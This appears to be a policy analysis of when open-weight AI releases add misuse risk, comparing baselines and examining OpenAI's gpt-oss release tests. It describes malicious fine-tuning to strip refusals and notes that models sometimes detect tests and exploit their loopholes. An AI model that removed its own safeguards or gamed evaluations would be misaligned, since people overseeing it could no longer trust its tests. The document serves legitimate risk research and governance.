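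The delay can be short. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and by 27 July Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3, which had done better than GLM-5.2 in the hacking tests by UK AISI and CAISI. If Z.AI had kept GLM-5.2 private, misusers would probably have had a better model within about two months. In the example, a two-month delay after the closed agent is fixed prevents only about 0.7 units (2 × 0.34).

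This reply assumes that the rival's model is equally good at the harmful task, that the rival actually publishes it, and that the first release does not affect the second. The LessWrong post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* warns that a release can make rivals' models arrive sooner if it reveals new training methods.

This reasoning also causes a problem when several developers use it. Suppose two of them publish equally capable models on the same day. Each can correctly say that its own release adds nothing, because the other model would be available anyway, but together the releases add 3.1 units over the year. Each developer's calculation is right for its own decision, but adding the two results would wrongly suggest that the releases were harmless. A government that can influence both developers should assess the releases jointly.

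### What could defenders do with a delay?

AISI argues that even a temporary gap between closed and open-weight models is useful because it gives defenders time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed systems can look for weaknesses and fix them before attackers get the same capability without safeguards. In July, AISI measured the gap at four to seven months, which is a rough estimate of how long defenders have.

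Open-weight models may also trail closed models by only a few months on the hardest tasks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios used by Irregular. Closed models solved their first scenarios in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has since done so. AISI warns that its own figure cannot predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

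How much the delay helps depends on what defenders do during it. Suppose that, in the example, defenders have repaired half of the weaknesses the open-weight model can exploit after six months, so each later month of access is half as useful to attackers. If the developer publishes immediately, the release adds 3 × 0.34 between months three and six and 6 × 0.17 in the second half of the year, or about 2.0 units. If the developer waits six months, the release adds only the second amount, about 1.0. The delay halves the risk the release adds in the first year, even though the same weights eventually become public. If defenders repair nothing, waiting still avoids the first three months of added risk, but the model is just as dangerous when it is released.

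A delay also hurts defenders, because open-weight models help them too. An organisation can run such a model on its own machines and check confidential code without sending it to a provider. A safe open-weight model is also more dependable because its release cannot be withdrawn. AISI counts it as a benefit that no provider can change or retire a model that someone already has. By contrast, when Anthropic suspended Fable 5, honest customers lost access too, including anyone using it to check their own software.

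It is unclear whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Zhang doubts that it does in cybersecurity, because defenders have to cover every weakness when an attacker needs only one, and because AI tools are still too unreliable for defenders to trust them in the systems that attackers most want to reach. Zhang also cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. This is a reason to doubt that the benefits to defenders automatically cancel out the risk, but the balance probably varies. A company that can install software fixes overnight gains more from a better bug-finding model than a hospital running equipment that nobody has updated in years.

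### Could the benefits outweigh a very large risk?

The LessWrong post makes the boldest case for accepting an irreversible release. It appeared in 2025, soon after Anthropic announced that it couldn't rule out Claude Opus 4 significantly helping people with basic training make biological or similar weapons. The writer estimates that open-weight models with that ability would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year, mainly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. The writer still thinks publishing them would probably do more good than harm.

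The estimate of deaths is very rough. It is based on a COVID-19 toll of about 30 million and an added chance of a similar pandemic of somewhat more than 0.1 per cent a year. An added chance of 0.1 per cent gives 30,000 expected deaths a year, so a figure of 100,000 requires either an added chance of about 0.33 per cent or deadlier pandemics. The estimate also compares the release with a world in which closed models have high-quality safeguards against helping with biological weapons. If closed agents were easy to misuse in this way, the release would add fewer deaths.

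The benefits are supposed to come from reducing a later and larger danger, that of people losing control of much more powerful AI systems. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies study a model's internal workings and retrain it freely, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. The writer expects AI takeover and other AI risks to kill about 20 per cent of humanity, or roughly 1.6 billion people. If that is right, publishing the models for a year would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the expected toll by more than one part in 16,000. If the later danger is a hundred times smaller, the reduction would have to be more than one part in 160, which is much less plausible for a single year of extra research.

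A commenter on *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* questioned the benefit to safety research, noting that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open-weight models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. By that reasoning, publishing only small models would preserve most of the benefit and avoid much of the danger. The writer replied that researchers did use models with 70 billion parameters and would probably use larger ones over time, but agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain. The writer also concedes in the post that open weights would matter much less for safety research if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

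Even on this view, irreversible release becomes a bad idea at some level of capability. The writer would probably oppose publishing models that could substantially speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help. Models that could speed up the development of new biological weapons would probably also be too dangerous to publish, though the writer is less sure about those.

### When does irreversibility matter?

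The permanence of a release matters little if closed agents would have stayed weak at refusing anyway, or if an equally capable model stripped of its safeguards is already in circulation. It also matters less when the harm depends on something outside the model that society can still control. For example, someone who wants to make a virus may need to order DNA from a commercial supplier. The LessWrong writer thinks strict checks on orders and customers could remove most of the risk from models that only help amateurs, but not from models that can help design new weapons. Governments can introduce such checks after a model is public.

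Irreversibility can be decisive for the first open-weight model with a dangerous ability, especially if closed developers can protect their models effectively and a single success could kill many people. In the example, the year's total counts every completed task equally, but one engineered pandemic would do more harm than a great many stolen passwords, and improving the closed models afterwards would be too late to prevent it.

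Being unable to withdraw a release also matters more when tests may have missed something. Bengio and colleagues warn that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. If a closed and an open-weight model both turn out, four months after release, to have a dangerous ability, the closed model's developer can suspend it that day, but misusers can keep running the open-weight model for as long as it remains useful to them.

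## Can a weak closed baseline serve as the standard?

A developer who says that a new open-weight model is no worse than the closed agents already on sale usually means that the release will change little and is therefore acceptable. Under Reading B, the comparison may support the first claim but does not support the second.

### Predicting a change and judging a risk

Risk managers in other industries treat estimating a risk and deciding how much risk to accept as separate jobs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the usual process. An organisation first decides how much risk it will accept. It then analyses the risk by estimating how likely and how severe each harm would be, and finally evaluates the risk by comparing that estimate with its limit. The behaviour of closed agents belongs in the analysis because it shows what misusers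 can already do, but it doesn't determine where the limit should be.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples of such limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing must be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. None of these limits depends on how safe a competitor's aircraft or reactor is.

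Koessler and colleagues also explain that the limit should come first because a company that has already built something has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. Closed agents vary so much that a developer who chooses one for comparison after seeing its own model's results could similarly pick one that makes the risk look acceptable. In Song and Qi's tests, Gemini-3-Flash refused 5 per cent of single requests and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused all of them.

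To predict what releasing an open-weight model will change, an analyst needs to compare it with the closed agent that helps misusers most, such as Gemini-3-Flash. But someone looking for a standard has more reason to choose Claude Haiku 4.5, because it shows what a careful developer can achieve.

Weak refusal does not prove that a closed agent is unacceptable, because risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, and a harm score measures neither. An agent that helps with half of all petty scams might cause a tolerable amount of harm if banks stop most of the payments, while one that helps one in a hundred would-be bioterrorists might be intolerable. The second premise of Reading B, that an agent which carries out many harmful tasks falls short of any acceptable standard, is therefore too strong. Reading B can rest on the weaker claim that nobody has shown the closed agent to be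 acceptable, so matching it does not show that an open-weight model is acceptable.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) describes two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming that people have only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so a comparison with today's closed agents is post-AI. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which kind they use. They worry that under post-AI baselines each new model can look safe while the combined risk from all of them becomes unacceptable.

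Suppose the risk of misuse in a world without modern AI is 100. Ten models come out one after another, and each raises the total risk by 5 per cent. Every developer compares its model only with the world just before its release.

| Release | Total risk | Added by this release | Increase on the previous total | Increase on the pre-AI world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 105.0 | 5.0 | 5% | 5% |
| 2nd | 110.3 | 5.3 | 5% | 10% |
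| 5th | 127.6 | 6.1 | 5% | 28% |
| 6th | 134.0 | 6.4 | 5% | 34% |
| 10th | 162.9 | 7.8 | 5% | 63% |

A rule that lets each release add up to 5 per cent would approve all ten, although the last one leaves the total 63 per cent above the start. None of the developers has measured anything wrongly. If R₀ is the risk at the start and R₁ to R₁₀ are the totals after each release, then

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (R₁₀ − R₉) = R₁₀ − R₀

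The post-AI figures therefore add up to the pre-AI figure, but someone has to record and total them. If each release decision ignores the earlier increases, none of the decisions will account for the total increase in risk.

Such a rule also rewards small steps. A developer whose model raised the risk by 63 per cent at once would fail, but could pass every time by publishing ten intermediate versions. A regulator who wanted the total to rise by no more than 20 per cent over ten equal steps would have to limit each step to about 1.8 per cent, but nobody knows in advance how many releases there will be. The American space industry had an easier version of this problem because it knew how many dangers it had to limit. According to Koessler and colleagues, it once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch. It later replaced these with a single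 limit of 100 in a million for all three, which kept the overall limit about the same.

Small steps are also hard to detect. Suppose the existing model completes 40 per cent of a set of harmful tasks and the new one completes 42 per cent, a relative increase of 5 per cent. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference with the usual statistical test, evaluators would need about 9,500 independent runs of each model. AgentHarm has 440 tasks. Comparing the first model with one that completes 65 per cent would take only about 60 runs of each. Testing both models on the same tasks would reduce these numbers, but the accumulated change would still be much easier to detect than any single step.

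The example assumes that every release adds risk. In the earlier model of the best available tool, ten equally capable AI models add no more risk than one, as long as misusers already know about the first and can use it. Total risk rises because models improve or reach new people, and better defences may offset some of the rise. But open-weight models have been improving quickly, as Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 showed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns, as Alaga and Chen do, that increases in risk from successive releases can compound even if each one seems acceptable.

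In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) draw a firmer conclusion, that an open-weight release must not depend on a comparison with the developer's previous open-weight release. They call this "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy", partly because nobody can effectively withdraw published weights. They accept that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but not as the only comparison. They also object to comparing it with every model already in circulation, because many of those lack adequate safeguards and can already do significant harm.

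Raman and colleagues say that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. That is true if each release may add a fixed percentage to the previous level. If risk starts at 100 and each release adds 5%, it reaches 163 after ten releases and 432 after thirty. If each release adds a fixed 5 points instead, it reaches 150 and 250. The risk keeps growing under either rule, but more slowly when the increase is a fixed amount.

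### Racing to the bottom and drifting there

The ten-release example leaves out that developers respond to one another. Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could fall when companies judge their own safeguards against competitors' weaker ones. In a race to the bottom, the least responsible company sets the baseline for everyone, because when it drops a protection, others quickly do the same to avoid the expense of keeping it. In the slower version, many companies each make a small concession. Each can reasonably call its own concession minor, and nobody notices the total effect.

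The same reasoning applies between closed and open-weight developers. A closed developer might relax its agent's refusals because an open-weight model already does the same tasks. An open-weight developer could then cite those weaker refusals when it releases a more capable model, and the closed developer could cite that model in turn. Each comparison might be accurate at the time, but the open-weight releases can't be undone.

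Williams and colleagues argue mainly from incentives, but some incentives work the other way. They acknowledge that a reputation for safety can attract customers and talented staff, and that a good safety record protects a company after an incident. A race to the bottom is therefore possible but not inevitable. The slower drift seems more plausible, because a series of small decisions can produce it without anyone behaving badly, if no one is responsible for their combined effect.

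Koessler and colleagues also warn that if companies' baselines include models competitors have not yet released, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Suppose two developers would both keep a model private if they trusted each other to do the same. Each expects the other to publish, so each decides that holding back would prevent nothing, and both publish. Their forecasts come true only because they acted on them. Forecasts of rival releases are still necessary for estimating what one release will change, as the earlier discussion of delays showed, but they are a poor basis for a rule that every developer may use.

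### Is "at least as good as the existing system" a precedent?

European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good"), which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This seems to favour comparing new systems with old ones. If regulators accept the principle for trains, a developer might ask why an open-weight model should have to be safer than existing closed agents.

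Releasing an open-weight model doesn't take closed agents off the market, so people can misuse both. A new railway signalling system, by contrast, usually replaces the old one, so the total risk stays about the same if the new system is equally safe.

*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for the replacement case, in which an organisation wants an AI system to take over an existing process. The organisation compares the two systems with each other because it often has no reliable record of the right answers to test either against. This is sensible when the old process will stop. But it assumes that the old process was acceptable, and Chen and colleagues note that people may consider long-standing systems safe by convention.

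The transport rule is a better precedent for a demanding standard than for a weak one, because its phrase "state of the art" normally means the best current practice. An agent that refuses 5 per cent of plainly criminal requests falls well short of that. A regulator applying the rule to AI misuse would naturally compare open-weight models with the best-protected closed agents, and most models stripped of their safeguards would probably fail that comparison.

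Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers. They mention a closer parallel in biological research. If several laboratories already work with a virus, regulators may consider the added risk from one more fairly low, while they are more likely to find work on a new pathogen unacceptable. But those laboratories operate under strict regulatory oversight that frontier AI developers don't face.

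### The asbestos analogy

Under the but-for test, a standard legal test of causation, something caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Marginal risk applies the same idea in advance, and both run into difficulty when several sources would each have been enough to cause the harm.

Williams and colleagues illustrate this with a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. If one mine had protected its workers, the other four would still have caused the disease. Each mining company can therefore truthfully say that its own negligence made no difference. Yet the mines together caused the disease, and courts in some jurisdictions would hold each company liable.

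The analogy suits an attacker who uses several models on one victim, such as one to find a flaw, another to write the exploit and a third to draft the ransom note, with substitutes available for each. It fits less well when a criminal uses only a closed agent, because the open-weight developer then contributed nothing to the crime, whereas every mine exposed the worker. AI misuse also involves a criminal's deliberate choice, which may affect who is liable. Williams and colleagues do not attempt a full legal analysis.

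Even so, the analogy shows that someone can correctly predict that their conduct will make no difference and still lack an adequate defence for it.

With accidents, unlike misuse, an equally dangerous second model can add as much risk as the first. Williams and colleagues point out that if one model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, a second such model could double the probability. (The exact figure is 1.99 per cent if the two risks are independent.) They expect other accident risks, such as bad medical advice, to grow with the number of people exposed. An open-weight agent that did harm on innocent instructions as often as a closed one would therefore cause more accidents overall if it brought in new users. For accidents, a weak closed baseline may therefore also fail to predict how much risk an open release adds.

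### Is absolute risk too hard to measure?

The main practical argument for comparing models is that absolute risk is very hard to estimate. Williams and colleagues agree that catastrophes are too rare and too dependent on circumstances to give good data, and that a comparison can be informative when the probabilities are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to determine decisions, though they think the estimates should inform them.

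The objection is sound, but it supports a weak closed baseline less than it seems to. Marginal risk is the difference between two levels of risk, so it isn't automatically easier to estimate than either one. Evaluators usually avoid the problem by comparing test scores instead of harm, and they can just as easily compare a score with a fixed number. Similarly, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use rough risk estimates to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs extra protection, and evaluators can test whether a model has reached it without calculating the chance of a catastrophe each time.

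Comparisons with competitors also have measurement problems. A company that wants to rely on a rival's weaker protections has to establish what the rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work. Williams and colleagues note that companies keep some safeguards confidential, and that watching a model's behaviour may not reveal all of them. An open-weight developer can test a closed agent's refusals from an ordinary account, but it can't easily find out how often the provider catches misusers. If it underestimates the provider's monitoring, it will overestimate how much help misusers already get, and its own release will look safer than it is.

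Estimating the risk without AI is difficult but possible, at least for harms that have occurred before. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a scenario into steps and estimates each one for a world without language models, using historical frequencies, past incidents and expert review. It then estimates how much risk language models add. According to Ziosi and colleagues, researchers have applied this kind of approach to nine models of cybersecurity risk. It is less useful for unprecedented events, such as people losing control of an AI system, because there is no past frequency to start from.

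Fixed limits also have a drawback, because they give companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates and that companies use outside assessors. They also suggest having different people assess different steps, so that no single assessor can easily steer the final figure. For a biological attack, one assessor might judge how AI affects acquiring a pathogen, and another how it affects releasing it.

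### Does a pre-AI baseline describe a world that no longer exists?

Blocking a release today won't bring back the world of 2023, so a pre-AI baseline is a bad way to predict what a ban would achieve. In the ten-release example, the world after the tenth release is 62.9 points riskier than the pre-AI world, but blocking that release would prevent only 7.8 of those points. Blaming the tenth developer for all 62.9 points would be the opposite mistake to Reading A.

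The baseline can still serve as a fixed point for measuring accumulated change, as long as it doesn't move whenever someone releases a model. Governments similarly measure warming from pre-industrial temperatures, although none expects to restore them.

A fixed year is a convenient baseline, but 2023 already had modern AI, and millions of people were using ChatGPT. Other things have changed since then, including the number of criminals and the quality of defences, and a simple comparison between 2023 and today would attribute the effects of those changes to AI. An analyst should instead estimate what today's world would be like without modern AI. That is harder to observe, and it will become harder to test by experiment as fewer people work without AI and more search engines include it.

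Alaga and Chen would let developers keep using post-AI baselines, but recommend that they state which baseline they use, say more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last recommendation is the hardest to follow with open weights, because developers cannot withdraw released models and would have to rely on other measures, such as stronger defences.

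### Why block a release that changes nothing?

The best argument against Reading B is that if misusers can already get the same help, banning a model protects no one and denies honest users the model. Petropoulos and colleagues list startups, teachers, governments and independent safety researchers among those users.

For a single release, the argument is correct if the added risk is zero and will stay zero. This requires that the release not reach new misusers, give existing ones a useful second tool, or become more valuable to them as closed agents get better at refusing. The last condition is the least certain when closed agents refuse weakly today.

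The benefits of a release should also be measured against what existing models already provide. If a new model only repeats what they do for criminals, it may also repeat much of what they do for teachers and startups, so it would be inconsistent to count only the added harm but all of the benefits. Open weights do give honest users more privacy, freedom and permanence, but misusers value these too. The case for a release is stronger where these features help honest users more than misusers, such as when a hospital needs to keep patient records on its own computers.

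Approving one release is also different from adopting a policy of approving every release that adds little risk. Under such a policy, all ten releases in the example go ahead. A developer who considers only its own model can ignore this, but a government has to consider what happens when its rule is applied to all ten.

The argument still has force when an equally capable model with its safeguards removed is already widely available. Blocking another model with the same abilities may then achieve very little, however unsafe both are. The right response may be to concentrate on defences, but it would still be wrong to describe the new model as safe.

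### Should the finding count against closed developers?

Weak refusal is primarily evidence about the closed agents. If a closed agent helps with serious crimes, its developer is best placed to fix it. It would be odd if researchers' discovery of the problem were used mainly to justify someone else publishing model weights.

Koessler and colleagues describe a system with two risk limits. A risk above the higher limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the limits, a company must follow a principle used in many safety-critical industries and make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". This typically means reducing it until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A closed developer that leaves out a cheap and effective safeguard can fail this test even if its agent's risk is below the higher limit.

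Some available safeguards seem easy to add, such as the short system-prompt instruction that raised GPT-4o's refusals on AgentHarm. Others, such as Agarwal and colleagues' scaffold, also block some harmless work, so a developer could reasonably hesitate to adopt them. The same principle would require different measures from open-weight developers, perhaps including filtering dangerous biology out of the training data.

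The weight an assessor gives to the closed agents' weak refusal should depend on who is making the decision. An open-weight developer can't improve a competitor's agent, so it can treat the weakness as given. A government may be able to make the closed developer improve the agent, and it would overlook that option if it treated the weakness as a fixed part of the baseline.

The finding shouldn't count against all closed developers equally, because some agents refuse far more reliably than others, and a provider whose agent complies may still catch the user. A fair judgement of a closed service has to account for both the model and the protections around it.

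### One limit for both kinds of model

A fixed standard could apply to both kinds of model. Suppose a regulator bars any model from giving a misuser more than a 0.25 chance of completing a particular harmful task. The earlier formula for a tool's value, q × (1 − rⁿ), gives the following results. In the last two rows r is zero, because the open-weight models no longer refuse.

| Model as a misuser could get it | Chance of completing the task | Result against a limit of 0.25 |
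|---|---|---|
| Closed agent, refuses 80% of attempts, 5 attempts allowed | 0.40 | Fails |
| Closed agent, refuses 98%, 5 attempts allowed | 0.06 | Passes |
| Closed agent, refuses 98%, 50 attempts allowed | 0.38 | Fails |
| Stripped open-weight model that can do 40% of such tasks | 0.40 | Fails |
| Stripped open-weight model whose filtered training leaves it able to do 20% | 0.20 | Passes |

The weak closed agent and the stripped open-weight model both fail the standard, and neither failure justifies the other. If the closed developer improves its agent, the open-weight model still fails. The standard also covers monitoring, because an agent that refuses 98 per cent of attempts passes if the provider bans misusers quickly, but not if they can try fifty times.

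A common limit would still be harder for open-weight developers to meet with equally capable models, because they can't rely on refusals or bans. The limit would hold both kinds of developer to the same standard for how much their models help misusers, though open-weight developers might call the extra difficulty unfair, and either kind could meet it by any means that works.

Raman and colleagues would go further and leave an extra margin of safety for open-weight models, perhaps by setting the threshold halfway to the level of a human expert. They also think some thresholds should ignore a model's guardrails. If evaluators test the model with its guardrails removed, they have already counted the loss of its refusals and shouldn't add a margin for it. An extra margin is still reasonable for dangers the tests missed and for later improvements by users, since the developer won't be able to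 correct either.

Under a fixed standard, people would still dispute where the limit should be and who should set it. Koessler and colleagues say that whoever sets it must weigh harms against benefits, decide how much safety measures may cost, and choose how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. The yearly probability that other industries accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51 to 78 per cent of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds.

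AI companies currently set their own limits. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI gold standard risk tiers convening* (2025) concluded that companies grade risk in different and sometimes incompatible ways, which makes the overall picture hard to understand. It called for a more standard approach that would still leave room for innovation. Özcan and colleagues propose basing how openly a model is released on its demonstrated safety and the risks of its context, not on precedent.

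A limit works best if it is set before the release of the first model that would exceed it. In the ten-release example, a regulator who capped the total increase at 30 per cent would have to stop the sixth release. Its developer could complain, with some justification, that it was adding only 6.4 points after five others had added 27.6. A limit on what any one model can do treats early and late developers alike, but if the first dangerous model has already been released, stopping the next one prevents much less harm.

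## How have release decisions and rules made the comparison?

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss and described in unusual detail how it had compared the model with others before release. It focused its risk testing on the larger of the two gpt-oss sizes, which has about 117 billion parameters.

### What did OpenAI ask about gpt-oss?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, OpenAI checks whether a model has reached the level it calls High. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they would otherwise have had.

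According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model as shipped did not reach High in any of the three areas. OpenAI then asked two further questions:

- Could a misuser train gpt-oss to reach High in biology or cybersecurity?
- Would releasing it significantly advance what open models can do in biology?

Whether a model reaches High depends on a threshold, while the marginal risk of releasing it openly is measured against other open-weight models. But the threshold also involves a comparison, because help counts only if it goes beyond what novices would have had anyway. If OpenAI counted the latest AI models among what novices already have, a new model would have to offer more help each year to reach High.

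### Malicious fine-tuning

OpenAI attacked its own model to answer both questions, using a method that *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* calls malicious fine-tuning. The researchers assumed a technically skilled attacker who had good training software and a computing budget of millions of dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

They first trained the model not to refuse, using reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero without reducing the model's score on a difficult science test.

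They then tried to raise the model's ability, which is q in the earlier formula. For biology, they trained gpt-oss to search the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory procedures in which it had to find errors inserted by o3, OpenAI's closed model. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

OpenAI asked METR and SecureBio, two organisations that evaluate AI risks, and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked highly urgent. For example, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting and more training data for that skill.

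Even so, the result may fall short of the worst case. The researchers acknowledge that their training data was limited and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also did not restore the dangerous biology data that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. They doubt that restoring it would quickly help a misuser much, because o4-mini, a closed model trained on about twice as much biology data, did about as well on the biology tests once its refusals were removed.

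### The results in biology

The table compares the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss with the helpful-only version of o3, three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and human experts.

| Test | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models | Against experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on obscure, hands-on knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 | Above the 80th-percentile expert, below the experts' consensus answers |
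| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Below the median expert |
| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | Level with all three, within the margin of error | Above the expert baseline |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly higher | Below the 80th-percentile expert |

The one-point lead over o3 is not robust. In the model card, OpenAI ranks o3 first on that test. The model card covers the released version, while the study used a slightly earlier one, so the figures are not exactly comparable.

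OpenAI could not rely on testing gpt-oss as released, because that version refused every question on the long-answer test and scored zero. After fine-tuning, it beat the expert baseline. The other tests replace dangerous questions with harmless laboratory ones, which models rarely refuse.

SecureBio ran four further biology tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned versions did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search.

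OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so most of these tests compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with rivals in their ordinary form. This probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added, which makes the small gap more reassuring. The study also does not show how dangerous the rivals could already become with fine-tuning. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

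### The results in cybersecurity

For hacking, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, and used the ordinary version of o3 because it refused just 0.7 per cent of the tasks. The fine-tuned gpt-oss came within three percentage points of o3 on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints.

Fine-tuning hardly helped gpt-oss, which had never refused these tasks and so had no refusals to remove. It mostly failed because it managed time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon. These are general weaknesses in agents, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to overcome them.

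The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. They thought a well-resourced group could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws on its own computers, but that the number would probably deter an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on someone else's network.

The cybersecurity finding was out of date within a year, when Kimi K3 completed a full attack on one of AISI's simulated networks. The two tests used different networks, so their results are not directly comparable, but OpenAI's 2025 result is not good evidence that a new open-weight model is harmless.

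### Did closed models' refusals count in favour of the release?

OpenAI's stated case for releasing gpt-oss was based on capability. It had already judged o3 to be below High in both areas, so a model generally weaker than o3 was probably below High too. That reasoning would hold equally well if the public version of o3 refused every harmful request. The comparison with other open-weight models did not involve closed models.

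The weak refusals of closed models affected how OpenAI set up the tests. In biology, it assumed that someone determined to misuse o3 could get around its refusals, and in cybersecurity it found almost no refusals. But OpenAI did not argue that closed agents' existing help to criminals made gpt-oss safe to release.

One reviewer suggested accounting for closed models' refusals. OpenAI summarises the recommendation in a single line, which apparently means estimating what someone could achieve by using a closed model where it answered and an open one where it refused. In an invented example, a closed model refuses 30 of 100 harmful questions and answers 60 of the other 70 correctly. An open-weight model correctly answers 12 of the 30 refused questions. Someone using both models gets 72 correct answers, so releasing the open-weight model adds 12.

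This is the same measure of added risk as in the earlier case of someone who misuses both open and closed models. OpenAI declined to calculate it because closed models had not refused its harmless stand-in tasks, apart from the long-answer test. The result would therefore have shown little about how an open model could help with real malicious tasks that closed models refuse.

OpenAI was right about its tests, but the lack of refusals is a limitation of those tests and does not show that closed models would have helped with openly malicious work. OpenAI would have needed to test that with tasks more like those in AgentHarm, where many closed agents refuse.

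OpenAI also published a comparison of refusals in ordinary use. On a set of difficult conversations, gpt-oss avoided unsafe answers about non-violent crime 69 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for o4-mini and 57 per cent for GPT-4o. These results cover the unmodified model's behaviour in chat, not agentic refusal, and OpenAI did not use them to answer either of its questions about the release.

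### The comparison changed during the tests

OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which SecureBio also used as the strongest open-weight model then available. SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Other developers then released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that both were competitive with gpt-oss in biology.

gpt-oss therefore appeared to add less to the open-weight frontier than it would have a few weeks earlier, although the model itself was no less capable.

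In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk, since small steps could eventually take open models to OpenAI's High level or its top level, Critical. Once OpenAI had published gpt-oss, other developers could include it in their own baselines.

A later open-weight release put more emphasis on timing. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026, citing the risk of misuse. Tse and colleagues report that selected security partners first tested the model under controlled conditions. Z.AI then widened access through its own service, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. Z.AI helped write this account, so the account is not independent evidence of how thorough the evaluations were.

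Staged release gives a developer time to find problems while it can still withdraw the model, but the developer cannot take back the weights once the last stage makes them public. Staged release also does not guarantee that the model will refuse harmful work. GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 attacks in Irregular's later tests.

### What do company policies allow?

gpt-oss tested below High, so OpenAI did not need to argue that a competitor's weaker safeguards justified the release. Several companies' policies have nevertheless allowed for that kind of argument. Williams and colleagues collected the relevant clauses as of October 2025. The companies did not write all of them with open weights in mind, so the last column of the table considers what would happen if a developer applied the same wording to an open-weight release.

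| Policy | Comparison it allows | Would weak closed refusals help the case for release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's High or Critical system lacks comparable safeguards | Only if the released model would still be better protected than the rival's |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival passes, or will soon pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Yes, if the rival's conduct poses a serious risk to the world |
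| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models of similar ability have weaker security | No, because security here is mainly about preventing theft of the weights |
| Meta, February 2025 | The same catastrophe could happen without this model | Yes |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Existing tools, including open-weight models, already offer the same capability | Possibly, if Microsoft counts what a closed agent will do as available help |
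| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research or existing tools already offer similar help | Possibly, for the same reason |

**OpenAI's** clause has the most conditions. To weaken its own safeguards, the company must rigorously confirm that a rival's system has the dangerous capability and lacks comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the company's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. The framework itself also requires the company to share information supporting that claim.

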